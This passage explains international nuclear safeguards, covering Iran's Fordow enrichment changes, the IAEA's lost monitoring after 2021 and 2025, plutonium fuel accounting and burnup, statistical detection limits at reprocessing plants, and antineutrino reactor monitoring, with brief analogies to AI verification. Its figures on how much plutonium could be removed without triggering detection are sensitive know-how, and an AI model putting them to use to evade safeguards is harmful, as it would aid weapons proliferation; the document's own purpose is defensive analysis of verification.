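On 25 November 2023, inspectors noticed that production at Fordow had changed, and Iran then said it had made the change three days earlier, according to the news agency JNS, which drew on a Reuters account of the IAEA's report. Combined output of uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow and the pilot plant rose from about 3 kg a month to about 9 kg.

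### The declared change of December 2024

A year later, Iran made a much larger change at Fordow and this time notified the agency. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna said that Iran had sent a letter on 2 December 2024 and updated the plant's design information. Iran then began feeding the two connected IR-6 cascades uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%.

This mattered because, on the earlier figures, taking uranium from 20% to 60% requires less than a third of the separative work of taking it from 5% to 60%, so the same centrifuges could make at least three times as much. Output at Fordow actually rose to nearly seven times the previous rate, averaging 31.9 kg a month over the next two months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a nonproliferation research group in Washington. Grossi had predicted an increase of about that size, The New Arab reported at the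 time.

Iran also started two more IR-6 cascades at Fordow to produce uranium enriched to 5%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Ramps Up Nuclear Program Ahead of Trump's Return*. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that Fordow could now enrich natural uranium in several successive steps at a single plant. Inspectors would then have fewer chances to notice material moving between sites.

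The IAEA asked for more frequent and more intensive safeguards, and Iran agreed within days, according to AFP's *IAEA says Iran agrees to more monitoring at Fordo enrichment plant* (2024). Nuclear Engineering International reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said inspections should naturally increase along with capacity. That is reasonable, because if a plant produces seven times as much and inspectors visit no more often, seven times as much new material goes unchecked between visits.

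Iran's safeguards agreement sets no ceiling on enrichment, so declaring the change made it lawful, although the output was just as useful for a weapon. The 3.67% limit came from the JCPOA, and Iran was no longer observing it by then. Inspectors could accurately establish what Fordow was making, but they had no power to stop it.

### How the agency lost continuity of knowledge

The IAEA's methods worked at Fordow. Inspectors saw the altered connections, and the laboratory found the unexpected particles. The agency cited the case as evidence that it could detect and report changes promptly. That claim holds for declared plants that inspectors could enter, but by then they could no longer monitor much of the rest of Iran's nuclear program.

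On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring measures. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly under the safeguards agreement, but they could no longer get daily access on request. The agency's cameras and other JCPOA equipment kept running, but under a temporary arrangement, Iran held the recordings and the agency could not view them. The hope was that Iran would hand them over if the deal was revived.

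This arrangement might have preserved continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment were. But for more than 15 months, the agency had to trust that it would eventually see the recordings and could then confirm they were complete. Any AI agreement that let the operator keep its activity logs for later inspection would carry the same risk.

In June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove its monitoring equipment. Inspectors removed 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant, and stored them under seal. After that, there were no new recordings for inspectors to recover.

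The most serious damage was to the agency's knowledge of centrifuge production. Inspectors could still count the machines installed in declared cascades, but not the rotor tubes and bellows that Iran's workshops were making. By February 2023, the agency had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about these parts even if Iran returned fully to the deal. It would have to establish a new baseline, and it could not rule out that Iran had made significantly more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. The Fordow inspections could not settle this, because nothing in Fordow's pipes would reveal centrifuges at an undeclared site.

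The agency regained some monitoring in May 2023, when it put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. It still needed access to their recordings and to those from before June 2022, and it had no way to fill the 11-month gap between the two sets.

### Since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place. The United States later joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for non-compliance,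 the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's facilities almost daily. By the time of the agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026, they had access only to the Bushehr power reactor, which they had visited twice in three months, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). None of the bombed sites had reopened to them.

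The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, more than ten times the 42 kg in the earlier example. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this figure is not a current inventory. The agency can no longer say where this uranium is or what condition it is in, and it has been unable to locate about 8,600 kg of low enriched uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

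Diplomats believe that the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran did not declare until 2025, is in the same tunnels, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors exposed the new connection at Fordow by comparing the pipes with the plant's design, but they cannot do this at Isfahan because they have seen neither. The agency also cannot use production records to estimate how many centrifuges Iran might have installed there, given the gap in centrifuge monitoring.

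In its November report, the agency said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions.

If inspectors return, they can weigh the cylinders Iran presents and compare the total with the June 2025 estimate. A shortfall would be harder to interpret than before the war, because bombing may have buried some of the uranium or scattered it from broken cylinders. Inspectors would have to distinguish those losses from uranium that someone had taken away.

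## Detecting plutonium diversion through fuel accounting and burnup

Bushehr, the last Iranian facility open to inspectors, is a power reactor that makes plutonium in normal operation. Inspectors therefore check where the fuel has gone and how long it spent in the reactor.

### How time in the reactor changes the plutonium

Much of the plutonium-239 that forms in uranium fuel soon splits and adds to the reactor's heat, but some captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures produce heavier isotopes. Plutonium-240 builds up later than plutonium-239 because it takes two neutron captures to form instead of one. In lightly irradiated fuel, its share of the plutonium grows roughly in proportion to the time in the reactor.

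Burnup is a measure of this exposure. It is the heat the fuel has produced, in megawatt-days, divided by the mass of uranium in tonnes. Suppose a reactor holds 80 tonnes of uranium and produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. After a year at full power, the average burnup is

3,000 × 365 / 80 ≈ 13,700 megawatt-days per tonne,

and fuel that stays for three such years reaches about 41,000.

Low burnup produces plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239, which weapons designers prefer. A US Department of Energy text republished by CCNR, a Canadian antinuclear group, describes weapons-grade plutonium as typically about 93% plutonium-239. Fuel-grade plutonium contains 80 to 93%, and reactor-grade less than 80%. Power reactors normally produce reactor-grade plutonium because operators leave the fuel in for years to get as much energy from it as they can.

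An operator who wanted weapons-grade plutonium from a power reactor would have to take the fuel out early and waste most of its energy. This would show in the operating records, which give the heat produced over each period and the location of every piece of fuel. An inspector can use them to calculate each piece's burnup and estimate its plutonium. Fuel removed after a few months would stand out, as would buying more fresh fuel than was needed for the electricity generated. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which have to shut down to refuel. Some run for 18 months between refuelings, so an extra shutdown would be conspicuous.

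Operators can also remove fuel early for innocent reasons. The Australian government's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* notes that power reactors produce fuel-grade plutonium in their first load of fuel and in damaged fuel removed after a year. An inspector who finds an early discharge therefore has reason to question it and can ask to see the damaged fuel. The records could also be false, so inspectors need to measure the fuel itself.

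### Could someone make a bomb from reactor-grade plutonium?

Specialists disagree about how much the grade matters. According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Grade and Weapons Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, all these grades are usable in weapons. The department rules out only nearly pure plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat. It accepts that reactor-grade plutonium is less convenient, partly because plutonium-240 emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. WISE, an antinuclear group, quotes the US conclusion that newcomers as well as established nuclear powers could make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium.

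The best-known evidence is a US underground test in 1962. The United States announced in 1977 that the device had used reactor-grade plutonium, and later added that the yield was below 20 kilotons. But the Australian government's *Plutonium isotopics non proliferation and safeguards issues* points out that the United States has never released the plutonium's isotopic composition. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely it resembled the plutonium in a modern reactor's spent fuel. The test also involved experienced weapons designers, so it is weaker evidence about what a newcomer could do.

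Some specialists, however, have proposed that the IAEA treat the two grades separately. They argue that reactor-grade plutonium is unsuitable for weapons and that safeguarding it wastes inspectors' time, according to the foreword to a study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2018), a US research group. A government with a suitable reactor and plenty of time would probably make purer plutonium, but one that was in a hurry and already had tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium might use that instead.

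The IAEA does not distinguish between grades of plutonium. It classes all plutonium as direct-use material unless at least 80% is plutonium-238, and the significant quantity is 8 kg whatever the burnup. Hans Blix, then its director general, said this position rested on advice from member states and the agency's own advisory group. The position also saves inspectors some work, because if the rules were looser for high-burnup plutonium, they would have to confirm the isotopic mix of every batch before applying them.

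### Counting fuel at a light-water reactor

A light-water reactor is one of the easier nuclear facilities to account for because inspectors can count its fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a group of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets and has an identifying number. The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero at a facility that handles only such items. Any other result means the books contain a mistake or something is missing.

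Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, writes that about two spent assemblies from a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of light-water reactor, contain a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors therefore must not lose track of even a few assemblies.

Inspectors count the fresh fuel assemblies and check the core while it is open for refueling. After the operator closes the reactor, inspectors can seal it. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings, while others have an electronic circuit that records every opening. As with sealed uranium cylinders, an intact seal lets inspectors concentrate on the fuel outside the reactor.

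After leaving the core, spent fuel cools for years in a pool, where cameras record any movement. Removing an assembly requires a heavily shielded container, which is hard to hide from a camera. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors have to check the assemblies again, though neither event proves that anyone has taken fuel.

Counting assemblies does not expose a dummy, so inspectors also check that the objects in the pool are spent fuel. The quickest method uses Cherenkov light. Radiation from the fuel knocks electrons loose in the water, and some of them move faster than light does in water, which produces a blue and ultraviolet glow. An inspector looks down into the pool through a viewer that amplifies the ultraviolet light. A steel dummy produces no glow of its own, although it may reflect some from neighboring assemblies. The glow is fainter in low-burnup fuel and fades as fuel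 cools, so old assemblies are harder to check.

Gamma and neutron measurements are more informative. A fork detector has two arms that fit around a fuel assembly and measure both. Much of the gamma radiation from fuel that has cooled for several years comes from cesium-137, which builds up roughly in proportion to burnup. Most of the neutrons come from curium-244, which forms only after a long series of neutron captures and so increases much faster with burnup. If an operator declared a burnup of 41,000 megawatt-days per tonne but had removed the assembly at 13,700, the assembly would have about a third of the expected cesium and emit far less than a third of the expected neutrons.

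These instruments have more trouble detecting a few missing rods. Lyman puts the plutonium in an assembly at about 4 kg. In a common design with 264 rods, each rod therefore holds about 15 g, and a significant quantity is spread over roughly 530 rods. If someone replaced ten rods with steel ones in each of 53 assemblies, the radiation from each assembly would fall by only about 4%, and small differences in how the operator had used the assemblies could easily account for that. The outer rods also absorb much of the gamma radiation from those in the middle, so missing rods there are even harder to detect.

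The IAEA's newer instrument for this purpose, the Passive Gamma Emission Tomography system, is a watertight ring that surrounds a fuel assembly and measures gamma rays from many angles. A computer then reconstructs a cross-section of the assembly, much as a medical scanner does. The IAEA considers the system capable of detecting a single missing rod. But each assembly has to be placed inside the ring, so checking a full pool takes much longer than looking at it from above. Cameras and seals are still useful because they reduce the number of assemblies that inspectors have to measure again.

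### Reactors that refuel while running

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, run on natural uranium. Machines push short fuel bundles through horizontal channels while the reactor is running, so the operator can remove fuel on any day. Inspectors therefore cannot seal the core between refuelings, and the operator can remove fuel after a short irradiation without a suspicious shutdown.

Inspectors use instruments that run continuously. Neutron and gamma detectors near the core record fuel bundles entering and leaving, and gamma detectors along the route to the storage pool count them again. If the first set records a bundle leaving the core and the second set does not, inspectors can start looking for it between the two.

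The bundle count is also a check on burnup. Suppose the reactor produces 2,000 megawatts of heat and discharges 15 bundles a day, each containing 19 kg of uranium. The average burnup is

2,000 / (15 × 0.019) ≈ 7,000 megawatt-days per tonne.

If the operator discharged bundles twice as fast at the same power, the average would fall by half. But the average would barely change if the operator rushed only a few bundles through, so inspectors also need the history of individual channels. (Researchers have proposed monitoring the core from outside by the antineutrinos it emits.)

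A bundle contains much less plutonium than a light-water assembly, so a diverter would need many more bundles. A small counting error therefore matters less, but there are far more items to track.

### When the fuel becomes a liquid

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium. Inspectors can then no longer count fuel assemblies, so they have to work out how much plutonium is in the plant from the volume of liquid in its tanks and the plutonium concentration in samples.

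Even the amount of plutonium that arrives at the reprocessing plant is uncertain, because nobody measures it directly while it is inside the fuel assemblies. The reactor operator calculates it from the burnup, and the plant first measures it accurately after dissolving the fuel. The gap between the two figures is called the shipper/receiver difference.

These gaps added up at the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan. In January 2003, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the estimate for the fuel it had processed. A few months later, the government revised its explanation, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg was probably stuck in the discarded metal tubes, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That left 59 kg unexplained. The government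 said the IAEA had endorsed its findings, but Lyman questioned how it could have produced such precise figures when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure.

The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but only about 0.8% of the plutonium in the original estimate. Errors in measurement and in the reactor calculations could plausibly explain a gap of that size, so it is not evidence of diversion, though the accounts alone could not rule diversion out.

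### Why a 1% error matters

As an equation, the MUF for a given period is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the plutonium present at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is what inspectors find at the end. Each figure has a measurement error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the MUF, written σ, is

σ = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²).

At a large plant, the flows in and out over a year are much greater than the stock inside, so errors in measuring those flows usually make up most of the total error. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% of the material at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant.

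Japan's much larger plant at Rokkasho is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Japan recovered no plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. One percent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At full capacity, even with no diversion, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

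An inspector has to choose a level at which to raise the alarm. To keep false alarms to 5% of years, the threshold must be 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance that a real loss will push the MUF above that level, the loss must be twice as large:

3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kg.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same method in 1990 and calculated 246 kg for Rokkasho, according to Lyman. The difference comes from a slightly lower estimate of the plant's annual plutonium. Either amount is more than 30 significant quantities.

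If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance with no loss at all. Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting diversion. At this scale, the trade would achieve little. If inspectors accepted a false alarm in 20% of years, their chance of detecting the 8 kg loss would still be only about 23%. They need a smaller measurement error or evidence from outside the annual accounts. (Unexplained computation at a large AI cluster raises a similar problem, because a small percentage of a very large total can still be a lot.)

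Balancing the books more often reduces the error, because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. The table is based on 8 tonnes spread evenly over the year and includes only a 1% error on the flow.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Standard error | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| 1 month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
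| 10 days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7.2 kg |
| 1 week | 153 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.0 kg |

On these assumptions, inspectors could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity by balancing the plutonium accounts every ten days. But a full inventory takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that stopped every ten days to take inventory would hardly operate. Near-real-time accountancy instead estimates how much plutonium is in the equipment while the plant is running. Those estimates have their own errors, which the table leaves out.

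Frequent balances are also less effective against slow diversion. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove only about 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Random errors partly cancel over time, so if all the errors were random, the 52-week total would have a standard error of about 11 kg. But calibration errors repeat every week and do not cancel, which makes the standard error of the total larger.

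### Monitoring the plant as well as the accounts

Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the IAEA always recognized that it could not use measurements alone to statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity from a plant the size of Rokkasho. The agency therefore added checks on whether the operator was running the plant as declared.

Detectors at the entrance to the storage pools measure gamma rays and neutrons from arriving fuel. Spent fuel emits both, while used reactor parts that contain no fuel emit gamma rays but no neutrons. Other instruments follow each assembly to the machine that cuts it up and check the leftover metal tubes for plutonium. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems.

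Inspectors also monitor the liquid in the main tanks. When the operator moves a batch, the level in one tank should fall and the level in the next should rise by a matching amount. If liquid leaves the first tank and does not arrive, inspectors can investigate that transfer, even if the amount is too small to notice in the annual MUF. They check the plutonium in process about every ten days, and an on-site laboratory analyzes their samples, which avoids the delay of sending them to Austria.

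These methods depend on knowing how the plant is built. Inspectors helped calibrate just under 100 tanks before the operator sealed the radioactive areas. During testing, they found that metal sheaths in an important measuring tank were trapping air bubbles and causing false pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away. After the plant starts up, intense radiation makes checking the pipes much harder than at an enrichment plant.

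Lyman doubts that this system would work as well with an uncooperative operator. Its developers named open cooperation between the agency, Japan and the operator as the most important factor in its success, and a state planning to divert plutonium would have reason not to cooperate. At Rokkasho, inspectors also share the laboratory with the Japanese authorities and take samples through the operator's equipment, so they need extra measures against tampering.

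A leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant showed that operators can be slow to notice a large loss. Liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, escaped from a pipe leading to a measuring tank. According to Lyman, the loss went unnoticed for about eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. The accounting staff found the first sign of trouble before the safety systems did. The plutonium stayed inside the building, but a deliberate diversion of that size would have needed a much faster response.

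### The plutonium stuck in Tokai's fuel plant

A separate plant at Tokai made reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, the operator noticed a lot of powder sticking to the equipment. Inspectors call this stuck material hold-up. By 1994, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities.

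The operator had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on a detector that could measure the powder inside the glove boxes. Its uncertainty was about 15%, or about 10 kg for a measurement of 69 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the detector could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and measure it more accurately. The operator resisted, and the dispute continued until a US campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made it public in May 1994.

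Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A spokesman for the operator said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

The timing was awkward because Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its plutonium. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, a Dr. Takagi said that diversion was unlikely but that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not locate the plutonium. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/452* (1994), North Korea soon accused the agency of favoring Japan. The agency had said it already knew about the hold-up and was not questioning it.

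The operator eventually agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and replace old glove boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than one significant quantity. The announcement came more than two years after the public disclosure, whereas the agency aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium within one month.

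## Monitoring reactors with antineutrino detectors

Seals, cameras and fuel counts are most useful while the record they create is unbroken. Physicists have proposed measuring antineutrinos from the core with a detector outside the reactor building, a check that depends much less on that record. The Soviet physicists Borovoi and Mikaelyan pioneered the idea in 1978.

### Why reactors emit antineutrinos

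When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, the fragments have too many neutrons to be stable. They undergo beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino, a particle with no electric charge and almost no mass. An operator therefore cannot run a reactor without producing antineutrinos. Each fission leads to about six, according to Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) in *Observation of the Isotopic Evolution of Pressurized Water Reactor Fuel*.

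A reactor operator cannot block antineutrinos, because they interact with matter so rarely that practically all of them pass through concrete, steel and earth. This also makes them very hard to detect. Roughly 6 × 10²¹ antineutrinos pass through a cubic-meter detector 25 m from a large power reactor every day, and only a few thousand interact with it.

Most detectors use a reaction called inverse beta decay, in which an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and produces a positron and a neutron. The detector contains a scintillator, a hydrogen-rich liquid or plastic that gives off light when charged particles pass through it. The positron causes a flash almost immediately. The neutron drifts until another nucleus captures it, which causes a second flash. Adding gadolinium, which captures neutrons readily, shortens the typical delay between flashes from about 200 microseconds to 28.

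Natural radioactivity mostly causes single flashes, so looking for pairs removes most of the background. Cosmic rays are a bigger problem because they can knock loose fast neutrons that produce a similar pair, so detectors work best underground.

Inverse beta decay requires an antineutrino with at least 1.8 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, which excludes about three-quarters of those from a reactor. Fission of plutonium-239 produces fewer antineutrinos above this threshold than fission of uranium-235, and their energies tend to be lower. As plutonium builds up in the fuel and uranium-235 is used up, the detector therefore counts fewer antineutrinos from a reactor running at constant power, and most of the drop is at higher energies.

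### How many a detector would count

The expected number of detections per second is

N = ε × n × M × (P / E) × σ / (4πD²).

Here ε is the detector's efficiency, M is its mass, P is the reactor's thermal power and D is the distance to the core. Scintillator contains about 7 × 10²⁸ hydrogen nuclei per tonne (n), and a fission releases about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules (E). The remaining term, σ, is the chance of a reaction, expressed as the effective target area of one hydrogen nucleus for all the antineutrinos from one fission. Physicists at the Daya Bay nuclear complex in China measured it as 5.92 × 10⁻⁴³ cm², as *A Decade of Discoveries by the Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (2021) reports. Combining the constants gives

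detections per day ≈ 870,000 × ε × M × P / D²,

with mass in tonnes, power in gigawatts of heat and distance in meters. For a one-tonne detector with 10% efficiency, 25 m from a 3-gigawatt reactor, this is

870,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 3 / 25² ≈ 420 a day.

As with gamma measurements, the random error shrinks as counts accumulate, from about 5% for one day's total to less than 1% for a month's. The detector could show a shutdown within hours, but tracking the slow change in the fuel would take months.

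An inspector also cannot tell from the total count alone why it has changed. A 10% fall could mean that plutonium had built up over a fuel cycle or that the operator had reduced the power by 10%, and the inspector would need the reactor's power record to know which. Measuring the antineutrinos' energies could distinguish the two causes, because lower power, unlike plutonium buildup, reduces the count by the same proportion at every energy. This requires a larger or more efficient detector, since the counts have to be divided among many energy ranges.

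### Tests at Rovno and San Onofre

Soviet physicists first put the idea into practice in 1985 at the Rovno power station in Ukraine, according to *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues, 2025). The Rovno group published a measurement of the plant's power in 1988 and had observed the effect of changing fuel by 1994.

The San Onofre experiment in California tested whether a simple detector could monitor a commercial reactor without interfering with the plant's operation. Its detector, SONGS1, held 0.64 tonnes of scintillator in four steel cells and stood in a gallery 10 m underground, outside the reactor's containment and 24.5 m from the core. The physicists expected to detect 407 ± 75 antineutrinos a day, and *Reactor Monitoring with Neutrinos* (2007) reports that they observed 459 ± 16.

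Bowden and colleagues analyzed 18 months of data from 2005 and 2006, using three of the cells because the fourth was unstable. The count fell by about 10% over a fuel cycle, as their reactor simulation had predicted, while the detector's response drifted by only about 1%. During refueling, workers replaced fuel containing about 250 kg of plutonium-239 with fresh fuel, and the daily count was about 35 higher afterward.

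In a simulation of a sudden fuel swap in the middle of a cycle, the detector's daily count had to change by about 12 for the swap to be detected. This assumes a false alarm rate of one in a thousand and a one-in-ten chance of missing a real swap. The estimated sensitivity was roughly 100 kg of plutonium-239, provided that the inspector also knew the reactor's power.

That is more than 12 significant quantities, or the plutonium in at least 25 spent assemblies at Lyman's figure of about 4 kg each. An inspector counting fuel could notice a single missing assembly. Removing 8 kg of plutonium would have changed the San Onofre detector's daily count by only about one. The detector was much better at confirming that the reactor was running normally than at detecting the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb.

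In November 2005, plant staff accidentally tested the effect of interference when they moved a neutron source closer to the detector. The number of single neutron-like flashes rose by 550 a day, but the number of pairs did not rise. Bowden and colleagues suggest that inspectors could watch the single flashes for signs that someone was using a neutron source to imitate a running reactor.

### Measuring the effect of plutonium at Daya Bay

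Daya Bay has six reactor cores, each producing 2.9 gigawatts of heat, and its physicists collected far more data than those at San Onofre. *Evolution of the Reactor Antineutrino Flux and Spectrum at Daya Bay* (2017) sorts the weekly results into eight groups by the share of fissions from plutonium-239. This share is about 15% at the start of a core's fuel cycle and rises as the fuel burns. Comparing the groups let the physicists separate the signals of uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

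The measured change in antineutrino flux with fuel composition did not match the standard predictions. *Analysis of the Daya Bay Reactor Antineutrino Flux Changes with Fuel Burnup* (2017) traced the mismatch to older laboratory measurements behind the predictions. *Comprehensive Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Spectrum and Flux at Daya Bay* (2025) found 5.0% fewer antineutrinos than an older model predicted, although two other models agreed with the measured total.

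An error of 5% matters to an inspector because it is half the change measured at San Onofre over a whole fuel cycle. Comparing a reactor with its own earlier cycles avoids most of the problem, since the error should be much the same each time. The error matters more when an inspector needs to estimate how much plutonium is in the core of an unfamiliar reactor. The Daya Bay experiment also used power and fuel data from the plant's operator, so it tested the physics but not whether the method could work without the operator's records.

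### Newer detectors

An inspector would prefer a detector that can arrive by truck and work above ground. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) describes ROADSTR, a prototype built by a group from US laboratories and universities. Its 36 plastic bars weigh 60 kg in total and are grouped in modules that one person can lift. The plastic contains lithium-6, which helps pinpoint where a neutron was captured. That location and the shape of each light pulse help separate antineutrinos from cosmic-ray background.

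The published tests measured how well ROADSTR recognized background events, but its performance at a reactor was still a prediction. Its shielding alone weighs 885 kg. The group estimates that a working detector would need at least a few hundred kilograms of scintillator to monitor a reactor of more than 100 megawatts from tens of meters away.

In Brazil, the Neutrinos-Angra experiment has a water-based detector in a shipping container at ground level, 25 m from a 3.95-gigawatt reactor core. The *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026) reports that the detector recorded an excess of antineutrino-like events when the reactor was on. This is good evidence that a surface detector can show whether a large reactor is running, but estimating the reactor's plutonium is much harder.

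Another experiment, at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, uses only about 8 kg of germanium. *Analysis of CONUS+ run 2* (2026) describes how it measures the slight recoil of a whole nucleus when an antineutrino bounces off it. This reaction can reveal antineutrinos below the 1.8 MeV threshold. The detectors are inside the reactor building and need heavy shielding, so they are not yet convenient for inspectors despite their small mass.

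Antineutrinos can also provide some information after a reactor shuts down, because long-lived fission products keep decaying. Abrahão and colleagues were the first to measure this weaker signal, using 17.2 days of data from 2017 when both reactors at the Chooz plant in France were off. Their underground detector, 400 m from the cores, recorded 106 ± 18 antineutrinos, compared with a predicted 88 ± 7. When the reactors ran at full power, it recorded about 900 a day.

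*Antineutrino detector could monitor spent nuclear fuel for clandestine activity* (Dumé, 2026) presented the measurements as a sign that monitoring could continue while reactors are offline. With an uncertainty of about 17%, this detector could not have revealed the removal of a few assemblies from cores that each hold 205. It also measured the combined signal from both cores and their storage pools. A detector at 25 m would receive about 250 times as many antineutrinos from a given source, but it would need good protection from cosmic rays to use them.

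### The simulated detector at Arak

The most favorable results come from a simulation of Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, which was designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat and could have made about 10 kg of plutonium a year. *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor* (Christensen, Huber and colleagues, 2014) models a detector of 10 to 15 tonnes in a shipping container against the outside wall, 17.5 m from the core.

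In one scenario, the reactor runs for 270 days and its core accumulates 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors then lose access for a short time. When they return, the reactor is running again, but they do not know whether the operator has replaced the fuel.

The detector could help because fresh and old fuel produce antineutrinos with different energies. Christensen and colleagues calculated that it could detect with 90% confidence, in about seven days, that the whole core had been replaced. With 90 days of data, it could detect a partial replacement that removed as little as 1.9 kg of plutonium. That amount is less than a quarter of a significant quantity, and 90 days is within the IAEA's three-month detection goal for plutonium in irradiated fuel.

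If the reactor stayed off, the detector could look for antineutrinos from the fission products instead. Inspectors could confirm within 30 days that the core was still there, as long as measurements began within a month of the shutdown.

The sensitivity of 1.9 kg is much better than the 100 kg at San Onofre because the simulated detector is far larger and uses the antineutrinos' energies as well as their count. The reactor is also small, so taking 8 kg of plutonium means replacing the entire core. At a large power reactor, 8 kg is a small part of the plutonium present. Christensen and colleagues write that the method would work as well for large commercial reactors, but the 1.9 kg sensitivity should not be expected to carry over.

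The simulation also assumes that the detector can reject enough cosmic-ray background at ground level. Its inspectors can infer the reactor's power from the antineutrinos without the operator's power record, but they need a reactor model and some knowledge of the original fuel. Christensen and colleagues acknowledged that the method still needed more rugged detectors, better background rejection and more precise knowledge of how many antineutrinos reactors emit.

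### Would inspectors use one?

The strongest reason to install an antineutrino detector is that it could recover lost knowledge. North Korea restricted inspectors' access between 1992 and 1994, and Christensen and colleagues noted that how much plutonium it had made before then was still unresolved. A detector that could measure the core after a gap in access would give inspectors a new starting point.

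In 2019, the US National Nuclear Security Administration asked a group of neutrino physicists and nuclear engineers to find out whether anyone needed antineutrino detectors to monitor reactors. Their report, *Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with 41 experts, including safeguards practitioners, reactor operators and policy specialists. The safeguards practitioners saw no specific role for the detectors at the vast majority of reactors under IAEA safeguards. They could already count the fuel, and they did not think measuring burnup directly would add anything they needed.

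Cost was another objection. A demonstration detector cost about $1 million to $5 million, while the IAEA spent around $100,000 on equipment per reactor site over five years. *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors*, an early paper by the detector's advocates, had called the technique "simple, cheap and reliable". Two decades later, several of the policy specialists interviewed still had questions about how sensitive and reproducible the measurements were and how inspectors would draw conclusions from them.

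These findings carry some weight because some of the people who reported them were developing the technology and had reason to hope for a more favorable response. The findings are less decisive for a reactor like Arak. Akindele and colleagues noted that operators had misused research reactors without the IAEA detecting it, and that specialists disagreed about how important this gap was. The agency already measures power at some research reactors from the flow and temperature of the coolant, which is cheaper than using antineutrino detectors.

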